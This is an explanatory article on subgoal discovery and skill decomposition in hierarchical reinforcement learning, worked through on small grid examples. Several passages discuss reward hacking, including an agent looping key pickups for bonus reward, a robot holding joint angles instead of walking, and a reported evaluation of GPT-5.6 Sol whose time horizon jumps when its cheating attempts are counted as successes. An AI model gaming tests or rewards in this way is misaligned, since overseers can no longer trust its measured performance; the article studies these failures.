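# Subgoal discovery and skill decomposition for reinforcement learning agents

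## Why long tasks are split into subgoals and skills

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent can choose behaviours that last many steps, such as fetching a key or crossing a room, as well as single actions. A designer may supply these behaviours, or the agent may have to discover them from its own experience. The idea goes back to the planning research of the 1970s, and researchers still disagree about which structure is worth finding. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) concede that nobody has a clear account of what makes such structure good.

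### A key, a locked door and a goal

Two rooms, each five cells by five, are side by side, with one locked door in the middle of the wall between them. The agent starts in the bottom-right corner of the left room. The key is in the top-left corner of the same room, and the goal is in the bottom-right corner of the right room. The agent picks up the key by stepping onto it, and opens the door by walking into it with the key.

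The *state* is whatever the agent needs to know to predict the effect of its next move: here, its cell and whether it holds the key. Its *actions* are the four moves up, down, left and right. A *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* is 1 on reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. Training aims at a policy with a high *return*, the sum of future rewards in which a discount factor γ shrinks each later reward a little more:

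G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, longer routes give smaller returns. The shortest route takes 22 moves (8 to the key, 7 into the doorway, 7 to the goal). The reward comes on the last move, so the return is 0.95²¹, or about 0.34. A route twice as long gives a return of 0.11. The expected return from a state is the *value* of that state. Under the best policy, the value is 0.34 at the start and 0.51 just after the agent gets the key.

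An untrained agent knows none of this and moves more or less at random. The chance that its first 22 moves follow one of the shortest routes is about one in 1.1 billion. A random walk on this grid does eventually reach the goal, but it takes about 660 moves on average, and about 107 just to get the key. If every episode stops after 100 moves, most episodes end without any reward, and the agent learns nothing from them. Larger rooms make this worse, because doubling the sides roughly doubles the shortest route but more than quadruples the average length of the random walk.

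Suppose the agent does stumble on the goal after 600 moves. Picking up the key mattered, and so did passing the door. Hundreds of the other moves were bumps into walls, and the single reward came after all of them alike. Working out which actions in a trajectory are responsible for a later reward is the credit assignment problem, as Luo, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a set of McGill University lecture slides, defines it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, handles the problem by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and correcting it after each step:

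Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. If all estimates start at zero, the first success raises only the estimate for the final move, because every earlier move led to a state whose estimates were still zero. The next success along the same route raises the estimate for the move before that. Information about the goal therefore moves back one step per success and takes 22 successes to reach the start. The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory essay, argues more generally that the length of the path determines how much training is needed.

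### Options, and one call from start to finish

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the usual formal definition of a behaviour that lasts several steps, which it calls an *option*. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy that picks the actions while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there. The option for fetching the key may start in any cell of the left room while the agent lacks the key. Its policy follows a shortest path to the key, and its stopping rule gives probability 1 once the agent holds the key and 0 before that.

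The agent begins in its starting corner. A higher-level policy, which chooses among options as an ordinary policy chooses among actions, selects the option for the key from those that may start there. The option's own policy picks a move, and the environment produces the next state. The stopping rule gives 0 for that state, so the option continues picking moves until the eighth one lands on the key. The stopping rule then gives 1, the option ends, and control returns to the higher-level policy, which can select an option for the door.

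Learning at the higher level needs only a small change to the Q-learning rule. If the option o ran for k steps, r becomes the discounted reward collected along the way, and the value of the state where it stopped is discounted k times:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

The key option takes 8 steps (k = 8) and earns no reward (r = 0). With ready-made options for the key, the door and the goal, the agent makes three decisions instead of 22, and the final reward begins to affect the estimated value of the first decision after three successful episodes.

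Sutton and his co-authors treat a single action as an option that lasts one step, so an agent can freely mix single actions with longer options. The agent can also stop an option before it finishes. They prove that if the value estimates for the current policy are correct, stopping an option whenever choosing again has a higher estimated value does not make that policy worse.

The terms *subgoal*, *skill* and *option* are easy to confuse. A subgoal is a condition to reach on the way to the final goal, such as holding the key, without specifying how to get there. A skill is any reusable behaviour that lasts several steps, and researchers use the word loosely. An option is a skill whose starting states, policy and stopping rule are specified. A subgoal can define much of an option, because the subgoal is a natural place to stop and a reward for reaching it is enough to train the policy. In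 their grid, Sutton and colleagues gave the target hallway a value of 1 and every other exit 0, and ordinary Q-learning then learned the way there from random movement. Some options have no subgoal, such as "follow the wall for ten steps".

A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the target as an extra input, so the same network can direct the agent to the key, the doorway or any other cell. It amounts to a family of options, one per target, and what it learns about one target can help with others nearby. A *decomposition* divides a task into such parts and specifies the order in which the agent may use them. People sometimes write this order as an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the task's current stage.

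### What the hierarchy is supposed to buy

Klissarov and colleagues group the claimed benefits by the problem each one eases. Exploration gets easier because the key is much nearer than the goal, and because an agent that commits to a behaviour for many steps covers more ground than a random walk, which keeps retracing its steps. Credit assignment gets easier for the reason given above. Skills may also transfer, so that an agent that can already fetch keys has less to learn in the next building.

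When planning, the agent computes with a model of the environment instead of acting in it. A few long behaviours cover the same stretch as many single steps, so the model's errors have fewer chances to accumulate. The last benefit is that people can follow and correct a plan such as "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor", whereas a robot's joint forces mean little to an observer. According to the survey, only some hierarchical methods produce behaviour that is this easy to understand.

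Sutton's group showed the planning benefit in a grid of four rooms, with two options per room, each leading to one of that room's hallway exits. Planning with single moves spread correct values outwards from the goal by one cell per round of computation, so after two rounds most of the grid still had its initial value of zero. With the hallway options, values spread to all four rooms in two rounds. The group called this a favourable case because the goal was a hallway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never reach it, and the agent needed single moves as well. The options still helped, and values were close to correct everywhere by the fourth round.

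### What a bad match costs

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, returned to a four-room grid and got a much less favorable result: an agent with options learned more slowly than one without. The agent had four options, one for each doorway, from the first episode, and could still use single moves. The options were sound, since the doorways are the natural subgoals and each option followed the best path to its doorway.

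The explanation is how the agent explores before its first success. All its value estimates are zero, so it picks at random among four moves and four options. Each option ends at a doorway at least five steps from the goal, so picking one undoes any progress the single moves had made. The agent picks five single moves in a row only about once in 32 tries, and those moves must also go in the right direction. The odds of reaching the goal shrink exponentially with its distance from the doorway.

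Withholding the options for the first 20 episodes fixed the problem, and so did preventing them from starting in the goal's room. Both agents then outperformed plain Q-learning. Where options can start may also help explain the disagreement with the 1999 experiments, in which options helped from the first episode. In those experiments, a hallway option could start only in or next to the room it served, whereas Jong's could start almost anywhere. The two studies also differ in the goal's location and in how often a move slips sideways, so the start sets are probably not the only cause.

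Much of the early work on discovering subgoals used experience replay to train new options, which means storing past steps and running the learning rule on them again. Jong and colleagues also compared an agent that used replay to build options with one that only replayed its experience, and the two improved equally. Some of the gains that researchers credited to subgoals may therefore have come from replay.

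The hierarchical agent that learned quickly in the experiments could use only options until it reached the last room, and only single moves once there. It therefore had to learn about only four doorways and about two dozen cells in a grid of 104. These restrictions sped up learning by ruling out some behaviour, which is safe only if they don't also rule out the best policy.

A fixed set of skills can easily rule out the best policy. Suppose the door in the key-and-door grid is already open in some episodes. The best route then takes 10 moves and returns 0.63. An agent that can only fetch the key, then go to the door, then go to the goal still takes 22 moves and gets 0.34, however long it trains. Klissarov's survey has a similar example, in which a door sticks and needs an unusual push that a fixed door-opening skill may never produce. Single actions can always express the best policy, so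 the advantage of a hierarchy is that the agent learns a decent policy sooner, though sometimes it can then no longer reach the best one.

Finding subgoals and skills also takes experience and computation, and according to the survey, it can take more than solving the task directly without a hierarchy. It makes most sense when many later tasks will reuse them, or when existing recordings or a pretrained model already provide some of them. For a single short task with no such help, plain Q-learning with replay seems like the better choice.

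### A subgoal is also a measurement

Holding the key is a sign of progress only when the door is locked, so it works as a measure in most episodes but fails when the door is already open. Designers face this gap between measure and goal whenever they express a goal as a number. The *true objective* is what the designer wants done, and the *proxy reward* is the measured signal used in its place during training. *Reward hacking* is gaining high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the true objective.

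Rewarding subgoals can give an agent a way to collect reward without finishing the task. Suppose the agent can also drop the key, and gets a bonus of 0.1 each time it picks the key up. Dropping it and picking it up again takes two steps, and if episodes have no time limit, repeating this forever is worth about 1.03, counted from the first pickup. Taking the key to the goal is worth only 0.59, so a well-trained agent will keep dropping the key and picking it up instead. Any bonus above roughly 0.05 is enough to cause this. Potential-based shaping, which rewards the discounted change in a score assigned to states, removes this loop, but it does not fix a subgoal that measures the wrong thing.

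Subgoals may make an agent easier to direct, because they let people check its work partway through a long task and shorten the unsupervised stretches between checks. But each added check is also another proxy that the agent can satisfy in a way the designer did not intend, and ten checks may offer ten such ways where the final reward offered one. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how the checks work and what reward the agent gets for passing them.

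Telling real success from a gamed measure is still difficult. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were scored as failures and over 270 hours when they were scored as successes.

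## Finding subgoals in the layout of an environment

An agent that starts without a map of its environment can build a graph as it moves, with a node for each state it visits and an edge for each move it observes between states. Many early methods for finding subgoals search this graph for *bottlenecks*, states that many routes share because they join otherwise separate regions. In the key-and-door grid, the doorway is a bottleneck because every route to the goal goes through it.

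A nine-state graph is enough to compare the methods by hand. It has two rooms of four states each, and each state is one move from every other state in its room. The ninth state is a doorway, one move from each of the other eight. An agent that starts in the left room and moves at random needs 10 moves on average to reach the right room.

### Scoring the doorway

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for states that turn up on successful trajectories and not on failed ones. Klissarov and colleagues write the score, called diverse density, as a product over recorded trajectories τ:

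DD(s) = ∏ P(s ∈ τ) over successes × ∏ (1 − P(s ∈ τ)) over failures

P(s ∈ τ) is the share of the trajectory's steps that the agent spent in state s. States that score above some threshold become subgoals.

Suppose the goal is the state R1 in the right room, and the agent has succeeded twice, by L1–L2–doorway–R1 and by L3–doorway–R2–R1. It has also failed once, wandering through all four states of the left room. The doorway makes up a quarter of each success and none of the failure, so it scores 1/4 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/16. L2 is missing from one success, so it scores zero. The goal also scores 1/16, so the agent needs an extra rule to exclude it. If the rooms had two doorways and each success used a different one, both doorways would score zero.

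This method needs several successes before it can start, so it can't help an agent find its first reward. Someone also has to label which trajectories are successes. According to Klissarov and colleagues, Stolle and Precup (2002) avoided this labelling by giving the agent many goals in the same environment and picking the states it kept passing through.

*Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) treats the graph as a flow network. It picks a source state near the start and a target state, usually the goal, and looks for the set of edges with the smallest total capacity whose removal leaves no route between them. An edge's capacity is the fraction of visits to its first state that continued along it. Raw counts would have given the heavily used edges near the start capacities too large for them to be cut.

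If the agent moves randomly on the nine-state graph, each edge out of a room state has capacity 1/4 and each edge out of the doorway has capacity 1/8. The minimum cut removes the four edges from the doorway into the right room, for a total capacity of 1/2. To check that the cut is worth using, Q-Cut multiplies the numbers of states on the two sides and divides by the number of edges cut. This cut scores 5 × 4 / 4 = 5, whereas one that isolates only the start state scores 1 × 8 / 4 = 2.

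The state at the far end of each cut edge becomes a subgoal. On this graph, the subgoals are all four states of the right room and not the doorway, because the doorway has eight neighbours. In an ordinary grid, where the doorway has one cell on either side, the rule picks the doorway or the cell just beyond it.

Menache and colleagues tested Q-Cut in two-room mazes, making a cut every 1,000 steps and averaging the results over 50 runs. The agent improved noticeably within two or three episodes and was close to the best route within 20 to 30. In the same maze, McGovern and Barto's method needed about 25 episodes to improve significantly. Each cut is computed from all the recorded transitions at once, so Q-Cut can find a doorway that the agent has rarely used, while a frequency-based score can identify it only after enough visits.

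The comparison with standard Q-learning is harder to interpret because the Q-Cut agent trained its options by replaying stored experience, and Jong and colleagues found that replay helps just as much without options.

Şimşek and Barto (2008) borrowed a measure from network analysis called *betweenness centrality*. Klissarov and colleagues give it as

b(v) = Σ w(s, t) · σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t)

where the sum runs over pairs of states s and t other than v, σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths between them, σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w(s, t) is a weight for the pair. Set every weight to 1 and count each unordered pair once. Sixteen pairs have one state in each room, and for each of them the only shortest path runs through the doorway. Two states in the same room are neighbours, so nothing lies between them. The doorway therefore has a betweenness of 16 and every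 other state has 0. (Counting both directions of travel would double the 16.)

### Options that cross the doorway

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same kind of graph using the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, rather than looking for bottlenecks. A has a 1 for every pair of neighbouring states, and D has each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal. If each state is assigned a number, L replaces it with that number times the state's neighbour count, minus the sum of its neighbours' numbers. An *eigenvector* is a set of numbers that L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, the numbers change slowly from neighbour to neighbour across the map.

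On the nine-state graph, try +1 in the right room, 0 at the doorway and −1 in the left room:

- A right-room state has three neighbours at +1 and one at 0, so L gives 4 × 1 − 3 = 1.
- The doorway has four neighbours at +1 and four at −1, so L gives 8 × 0 − 0 = 0.
- A left-room state gives 4 × (−1) − (−3) = −1.

The numbers come out unchanged, so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The only smaller eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same number everywhere, so it points nowhere. (Machado's group used a rescaled Laplacian in their experiments. On this graph it has the same eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1/4.)

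An *eigenoption* is an option whose policy maximises the change in this number, e:

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

Starting in the left room, the agent gets a reward of +1 for stepping into the doorway and another +1 for stepping into the right room. Moving within the right room gives 0, and going back to the doorway gives −1. The option stops where no action has a positive expected return under this reward. It continues at the doorway, where the agent can still gain +1, and stops in the right room after two moves.

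A bottleneck option is rewarded only for reaching the doorway, and it ends there. If the agent then takes a random step, it returns to the left room half the time. The eigenoption avoids this by continuing into the right room, and reversing the sign of its reward gives a second option for the way back. The rewards over a round trip sum to zero before discounting, whereas an agent can keep collecting the key bonus by dropping the key and picking it up again.

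Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues vary over shorter distances and produce shorter options, some of which stay within a room. In the four-room grid, the fifth eigenoption was the first to stop at the entrance to a doorway.

To measure exploration, Machado and colleagues computed the *diffusion time*, the expected number of steps a random walk takes between two randomly chosen states. In the four-room grid, adding options to reach the doorways increased the diffusion time because they kept bringing the agent back there, as in Jong's experiments. Adding only a few eigenoptions also increased it, but adding enough of them reduced it to well below its value with single moves alone.

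Agents then had to learn to get from one corner to the opposite one in episodes of 100 steps. Eigenoptions improved the results in most cases, but again not when there were only a few of them. The best results came with 64 options, a lot for maps of this size (the open grid has 100 cells).

Bottlenecks can still help with planning. A planner with doorway options still considers every individual move, so the options only add shortcuts, and doorways lie on many shortest paths. *Successor Options* (2019) instead targets a landmark state inside each well-connected region, from which the agent can easily reach the rest of it.

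Sixty-four options are also a lot to learn. Klissarov and colleagues explain that *covering options*, which Jinnai and colleagues introduced in 2019, need only the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue. The method adds an option that connects a state where that eigenvector is lowest to one where it is highest, here a state in the left room and one in the right. This is meant to shorten the *cover time*, roughly how long a random policy takes to visit every state. If the option counts as a new edge in the nine-state graph, the second-smallest eigenvalue rises from 1 to about 1.35, which indicates that the graph is better connected. The agent can then recompute the eigenvector and add another option.

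Later work repeats this process as the agent explores more of the environment. In *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023), the agent estimates eigenvectors from what it has seen, turns them into options, uses those options to explore further, and then estimates the eigenvectors again. The paper reports that the agent maximises reward faster with this cycle, even counting the experience it uses for discovery.

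### Building backwards from the goal

In 2009, Konidaris and Barto proposed *skill chaining*, which works backwards from the goal so that one option stops where another can usefully start. None of the methods above guarantees this. Klissarov and colleagues describe the skill chaining procedure in detail.

The agent first trains an option to reach the goal and learns from which states that option usually succeeds. It then trains another option to reach any of those states, learns where that one succeeds, and repeats this until an option succeeds from the start state. Running the options in reverse order of training then takes the agent from the start to the goal.

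In the key-and-door grid, suppose each option has a time limit that lets it cover about one room. The option for the goal works from the right room. The next option has to enter the right room, and it succeeds from the left room only when the agent is holding the key. The subgoal of the option after that is therefore to pick up the key. Chaining finds this subgoal without searching for bottlenecks. With a longer time limit and a good enough policy, a single option might cover the whole task, so the division into options depends on how far each policy can reliably take the agent.

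The agent has to learn where each option works. Early versions waited for an option to finish and then trained a classifier on the states from successful and failed runs. Bagaria and colleagues (2023) replaced the classifier with an estimate I(s) of the option's chance of success from state s, which the agent corrects after every step by a fraction of

δ = g(s′) + (1 − g(s′)) I(s′) − I(s)

Here g(s′) is 1 if the next state meets the subgoal and 0 otherwise. If the option's estimated chance of success is 50% in the current state and 80% in the next, δ is 0.3 and the estimate for the current state goes up.

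A low estimate can mean that the option fails from that state or just that the agent has little data there. The agent is therefore optimistic about an option when deciding whether to start it, but not when choosing which states the next option in the chain should aim for.

Skill chaining builds backward from the goal, so the agent must first reach the goal at least once, through exploration or from a demonstration. Klissarov and colleagues say that skill chaining learns faster than non-hierarchical methods on goal-reaching tasks, and recommend pairing it with options that are better at exploring. *Deep skill graphs*, a later extension, connect many interesting states by chains, so the agent can start building them before it knows the task's goal. Another weakness of skill chaining is that it trains the agent to bring every feature of the state into the right range, even features that don't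 affect the task.

### Where the map fails

The graph quickly becomes too large. Menache and colleagues found cuts with an algorithm whose worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states can take up to eight times as long. In a continuous state space, such as a robot's joint angles, the agent may never visit exactly the same state twice. Its trajectories then share no nodes, so the algorithm can't find a useful cut.

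Eigenvectors scale better to large environments, because a neural network can approximate them without listing the states. The network is trained to give similar outputs for observations that occur close together in time, and to make each output capture a different direction. Machado and colleagues tried a simpler approach on Atari games. They collected 25,000 distinct transitions between memory states of the console and computed eigenvectors from the differences, which gave 1,024 options. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one option scored 28 points without using the game's reward, close to the best algorithms of the time. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, options went to ladders, ropes and doors. But the researchers picked these examples after examining all 1,024 options, and the agent chose its moves by looking one step ahead in the emulator. Machado and colleagues call the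 evidence anecdotal.

Klissarov and colleagues report that neural approximations have since produced useful options in continuous control and 3D navigation. Most of the objectives used to train these approximations assume that the agent can sample states evenly from the whole environment, which it can't do before it has explored. Researchers work around this by enlarging the explored region in stages.

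A partial map can also show bottlenecks that don't exist in the environment. If an agent has crossed an open hall only once, along a line of five cells, the middle cell lies between four pairs of others and has the highest betweenness on the map, even though it is ordinary open floor. L-Cut, a later relative of Q-Cut, uses small graphs from single episodes, which saves computation but presumably makes this mistake more likely. One-way moves also cause problems for Laplacian methods, because the standard Laplacian treats edges as two-way. Theophilou and Şimşek (2025) added visit counts to the Laplacian representation. According to Klissarov and colleagues, this improved exploration and handled such environments better, though only where the agent could keep a table of states.

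Even a perfect map doesn't show which bottlenecks matter for the task. Şimşek and Barto tried to account for the task by setting the weight w(s, t) to the expected reward for travelling from s to t. Suppose the agent always starts in the left room of the nine-state graph and the only reward is for reaching a goal in that same room. The doorway still scores 4, for the four routes from the right room to the goal, and every other state scores 0, so the doorway is the method's top subgoal even though the agent has no reason to use it.

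Subgoals chosen without regard to reward, such as doorways, are easier to reuse because the layout stays the same when the goal moves. Tse and colleagues (2025) sought a compromise, using eigenvectors that depend on both reward and layout, and their options explored differently around regions of negative reward.

### Learned graphs and causal subgoals

Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Enhancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Subgoal Graph Learning*, also use a graph, but its nodes are subgoals in a compressed representation of states that the agent learns. The graph records which subgoals are close together in time. The agent updates the graph as it explores and heads for subgoals at the boundary of the explored region. It also imitates its own past experience, both to return to that boundary and to train its policies.

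An incomplete map hinders this agent much less, because it uses the edge of the map to decide where to go next. Zhang and Xing report faster exploration and better results than existing methods on long continuous-control tasks. But the edge of the map, like a doorway, may have nothing to do with the task.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) address the relevance of subgoals directly in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*. The agent learns by experiment a graph of which subgoals are prerequisites for which others. In their example, an agent needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe, and only the pickaxe earns a reward.

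The agent first learns to collect the items that have no prerequisites, here wood and stone. It then chooses one of them, say stone, and plays several episodes in which it deliberately collects stone and otherwise acts at random. This probably reveals nothing, because stone alone doesn't make a pickaxe. When the agent deliberately collects wood as well, pickaxes sometimes appear in the data, so it infers that both items are prerequisites and trains a policy for making a pickaxe.

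The agent infers the links by using a weighted sum of the items it had one step earlier to predict whether it will have each item. A penalty pushes unneeded weights to zero, and the agent treats items that keep a positive weight as prerequisites.

With dozens of items, the order of the experiments matters. One of the rules that Khorasani and colleagues propose picks the item with the largest estimated causal effect on the final goal:

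effect = E[goal | do(item = 1)] − E[goal | do(item = 0)]

The "do" means that the agent's intervention, not chance, determines whether it has the item. If every door is already open, the key's effect is zero. Betweenness can't make this distinction because it only counts routes.

They also compare the effort required by targeted experiments with that required when items are chosen at random. If n subgoals form a tree in which each leads to b others, the targeted effort grows no faster than b log² n, and the random effort grows at least as fast as b n². In sparse random graphs, the targeted effort grows no faster than n^(4/3 + 2c/3) log n, and the random effort grows at least as fast as n². Here c is between 0 and 1 and rises with the density of links, and the guaranteed advantage of targeting disappears as c approaches 1.

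The proof assumes that the agent infers the links without error. In 2D-Minecraft, a simplified crafting game with a reward only for the final item, it did not:

| Method for inferring links | Missing links | Extra links | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khorasani and colleagues | 6.0 | 6.3 | 12.3 |
| Earlier general-purpose method | 4.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 |

The new method misses slightly more real prerequisite links but adds far fewer false ones. That seems better overall, since each false prerequisite can lead the agent to pursue something it doesn't need. Agents that used the new method also learned faster than otherwise identical agents that used the old one. Every version of the full system that the team compared with five earlier approaches learned faster than all of them, including PPO, a standard algorithm with no hierarchy.

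These results depend on much prior knowledge. The agent receives observations already separated into meaningful variables and is told from the start which of them are resources. The designer also supplies the candidate subgoals, so the agent learns only how they depend on one another. The theory also assumes that an achieved subgoal stays achieved, which is false of holding a key that the agent can drop. EPFL's *Causal Subgoal Discovery for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a student project description from Khorasani's laboratory, proposes having the agent find the candidates too, by detecting causal bottlenecks in its exploration data.

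## Learning distinct skills without a task reward

Graph methods find places worth reaching and then train options to reach them. Another family of methods trains a set of skills at once, with no reward from the task. The agent earns reward for visiting states that reveal which skill it is following. If an observer can identify the skill from the agent's position alone, the choice of skill reliably affects where the agent goes.

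### From empowerment to skills

*Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another. Give every skill a label, draw a label Z at random, let the agent follow that skill, and call a state it visits S. The mutual information is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the state, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H is entropy, the average of −log p over the possible outcomes, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Four equally likely labels have an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39 nats. The mutual information is also about 1.39 nats if the state always identifies the label, and zero if all four skills visit the same states equally often.

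The idea grew out of *empowerment*, a measure of an agent's influence over its future that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the channel capacity between the agent's actions and its later sensor readings, which is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can produce. In the middle of a room in the key-and-door grid, one move can lead to four different cells, so the agent's one-step empowerment is log 4, or 1.39 nats. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls and leave the agent where it is, so there are only three outcomes and its empowerment is log 3, or 1.10 nats. Empowerment also depends on the choice of sensor. The formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a sensor that selects which parts of the state the agent seeks to control.

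*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, applied this to options. The agent picks an option and follows it until it stops, and a classifier then predicts the option from the first and last states. The reward is high when the prediction is confident and correct. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) explains that this reward discourages exploration because it penalises new states, which the classifier has not yet learned to link to the options that led there. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) found that randomness in the environment biases the reward in a variant that treats single actions as the options.

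### One round of DIAYN

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, developed the best-known version, DIAYN. With four equally likely skills, one round of training goes like this:

1. The agent draws a label z, say skill 2, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. The policy, which takes the label as an extra input, picks an action, and the environment produces a state s.
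3. The classifier sees s but not the label, and outputs a probability q(z | s) for each skill.
4. The agent receives the reward r = log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is 1/4.
5. The classifier trains to predict the label better, and the policy trains to earn more of this reward.

| Classifier's confidence in the correct skill | Reward in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
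| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.92 |

The average reward can't exceed the true mutual information, and equals it when the classifier's probabilities are correct. Training the classifier and training the policy therefore both raise the average reward, which avoids much of the instability of methods that train two networks against each other.

Although the term −log p(z) is the same for every skill, it makes the reward positive on every step where the classifier beats chance. Without it, a confidence of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11 per step, and the agent does best by ending the episode as soon as it can.

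DIAYN also keeps p(z), the distribution it samples skills from, fixed. Variational intrinsic control learns this distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues found that it soon sampled only a handful of skills, because it picked the more distinct ones more often and so gave them most of the training.

The policy also receives a small bonus for acting randomly. A skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will stray into them and lower the classifier's confidence, so the bonus pushes skills apart. In a grid world, two skills score best when they split the cells evenly, and the bonus favours splits with shorter borders. In two rooms joined by an open door, this favours one skill per room, with the border at the doorway, although the agent never builds a graph.

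On simulated robots, DIAYN produced running, hopping, flipping and falling over. The four-legged Ant learned to walk in many curves but never in a straight line. On several benchmark tasks, one of the skills solved the task although the agent had never received the task's reward. A higher-level policy then learned to take Ant through five waypoints in a set order by choosing a new skill every 100 steps, and did better than three algorithms without a hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues note that most skills of this kind can start anywhere and run for a fixed number of steps, so they have no subgoal at which to stop when used as options.

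### Full reward for standing still

Suppose that all four skills start in the bottom-right corner of the left room. Each goes to a different one of the four nearest cells in the bottom row and stays there by walking into the wall. The classifier soon learns which cell belongs to which skill, and almost every step then gives a reward close to 1.39, the maximum. The farthest of these cells is three moves away, while the key is eight moves away. A skill that fetched the key and went through the door could get no more reward per step, and would get less at first because the classifier would not yet have learned to link the new cells to that skill.

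Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a slight difference is enough to tell two skills apart, so they added a bonus for randomness to counter this. But the bonus has a weight of 0.1, so even a completely random choice among four moves adds only 0.14 per step. Spreading out still scores slightly higher in this grid, but the incentive is weak.

Shortcuts are even easier to find with robots. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) points out that Ant can maximise such an objective by holding its joints at a slightly different angle for each skill, which is easier to learn than walking. This is reward hacking, because the objective rewards skills that a classifier can tell apart, while the designer wants varied and useful behaviour. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, since it could tell skills apart by even smaller differences. Mutual information doesn't account for distance,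 so by this measure two neighbouring cells are as different as two cells in separate rooms.

### Predictable effects

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, saw another weakness in DIAYN. The same skill could take Ant along very different paths on different runs, which makes it hard to plan with. Their method, DADS, replaces the classifier with a model that predicts the next state s′ from the current state and the skill. Its objective is

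I(s′; z | s) = H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | s, z)

The first term is large when different skills lead from the same state to different places. The second is small when each skill's own effect is predictable. The reward for a step is approximately

r = log [ q(s′ | s, z) / average of q(s′ | s, zᵢ) ]

where the average runs over skills zᵢ drawn at random. Suppose the model gave the cell that the agent actually reached a probability of 0.7 under the current skill and 0.1 under each of three others. The average over the four is 0.25, and the reward is log 2.8, or 1.03. If all four skills moved at random, the ratio would be 1 and the reward zero.

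Skills from DADS varied much less from run to run. The two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to run in both directions, but DADS discouraged flips because the landing is hard to predict.

The model also lets the agent plan with skills it already has. Given a task, the agent simulates several sequences of skills, picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward, runs its first skill for a while and plans again. Ant got closer to its goals this way than with a standard model-based method trained on the test goal itself, though DADS had reward-free training beforehand. A learned higher-level policy could also steer Ant to goals with DADS skills, but not with DIAYN skills.

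Both methods received a strong hint in these comparisons. The network that told skills apart saw only Ant's horizontal position, so changing a joint angle earned no reward. Predictability alone doesn't rule out standing still, since a motionless robot is very predictable.

### Distance in time steps

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) includes the distance between states in its objective, measured as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. This measure works even when the agent sees only camera images, where a difference in pixels means little. Earlier methods used other distances. For example, *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) assigned larger distances to changes that were hard to achieve with the current skills, and its agents learned both to walk and to manipulate objects.

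In METRA, a network φ maps each state to a point in a small space, and a skill z is a direction in that space. The reward is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z, subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for states one step apart

This resembles the reward for an eigenoption, except that φ is trained together with the skills. Suppose φ gives a cell's column and row in an open grid, and the skill is "right", z = (1, 0). The reward is 1 for a step right, −1 for a step left, and 0 for a step up or down. Standing still also gives 0, so the DIAYN shortcut no longer produces any reward. Before discounting, the rewards add up to the net distance moved in the skill's direction. The constraint prevents the network from raising the reward just by stretching φ.

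The agent repeatedly collects episodes with random skills, trains φ to increase the same quantity within the constraint, and trains the policy on the reward. To reach a goal g, it can then use the skill that points from φ(s) to φ(g), with no further training.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA learned varied ways of moving around for a four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images alone, with the floor coloured to make the robot's position visible. METRA also did best on all five goal-reaching tasks. Much of the evaluation measures how much ground the agent covers, which is close to what METRA rewards, so the results are more convincing for navigation than for skills in general. The method also treats the distance between two states as the same in both directions, which could be too restrictive where many moves are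 one-way.

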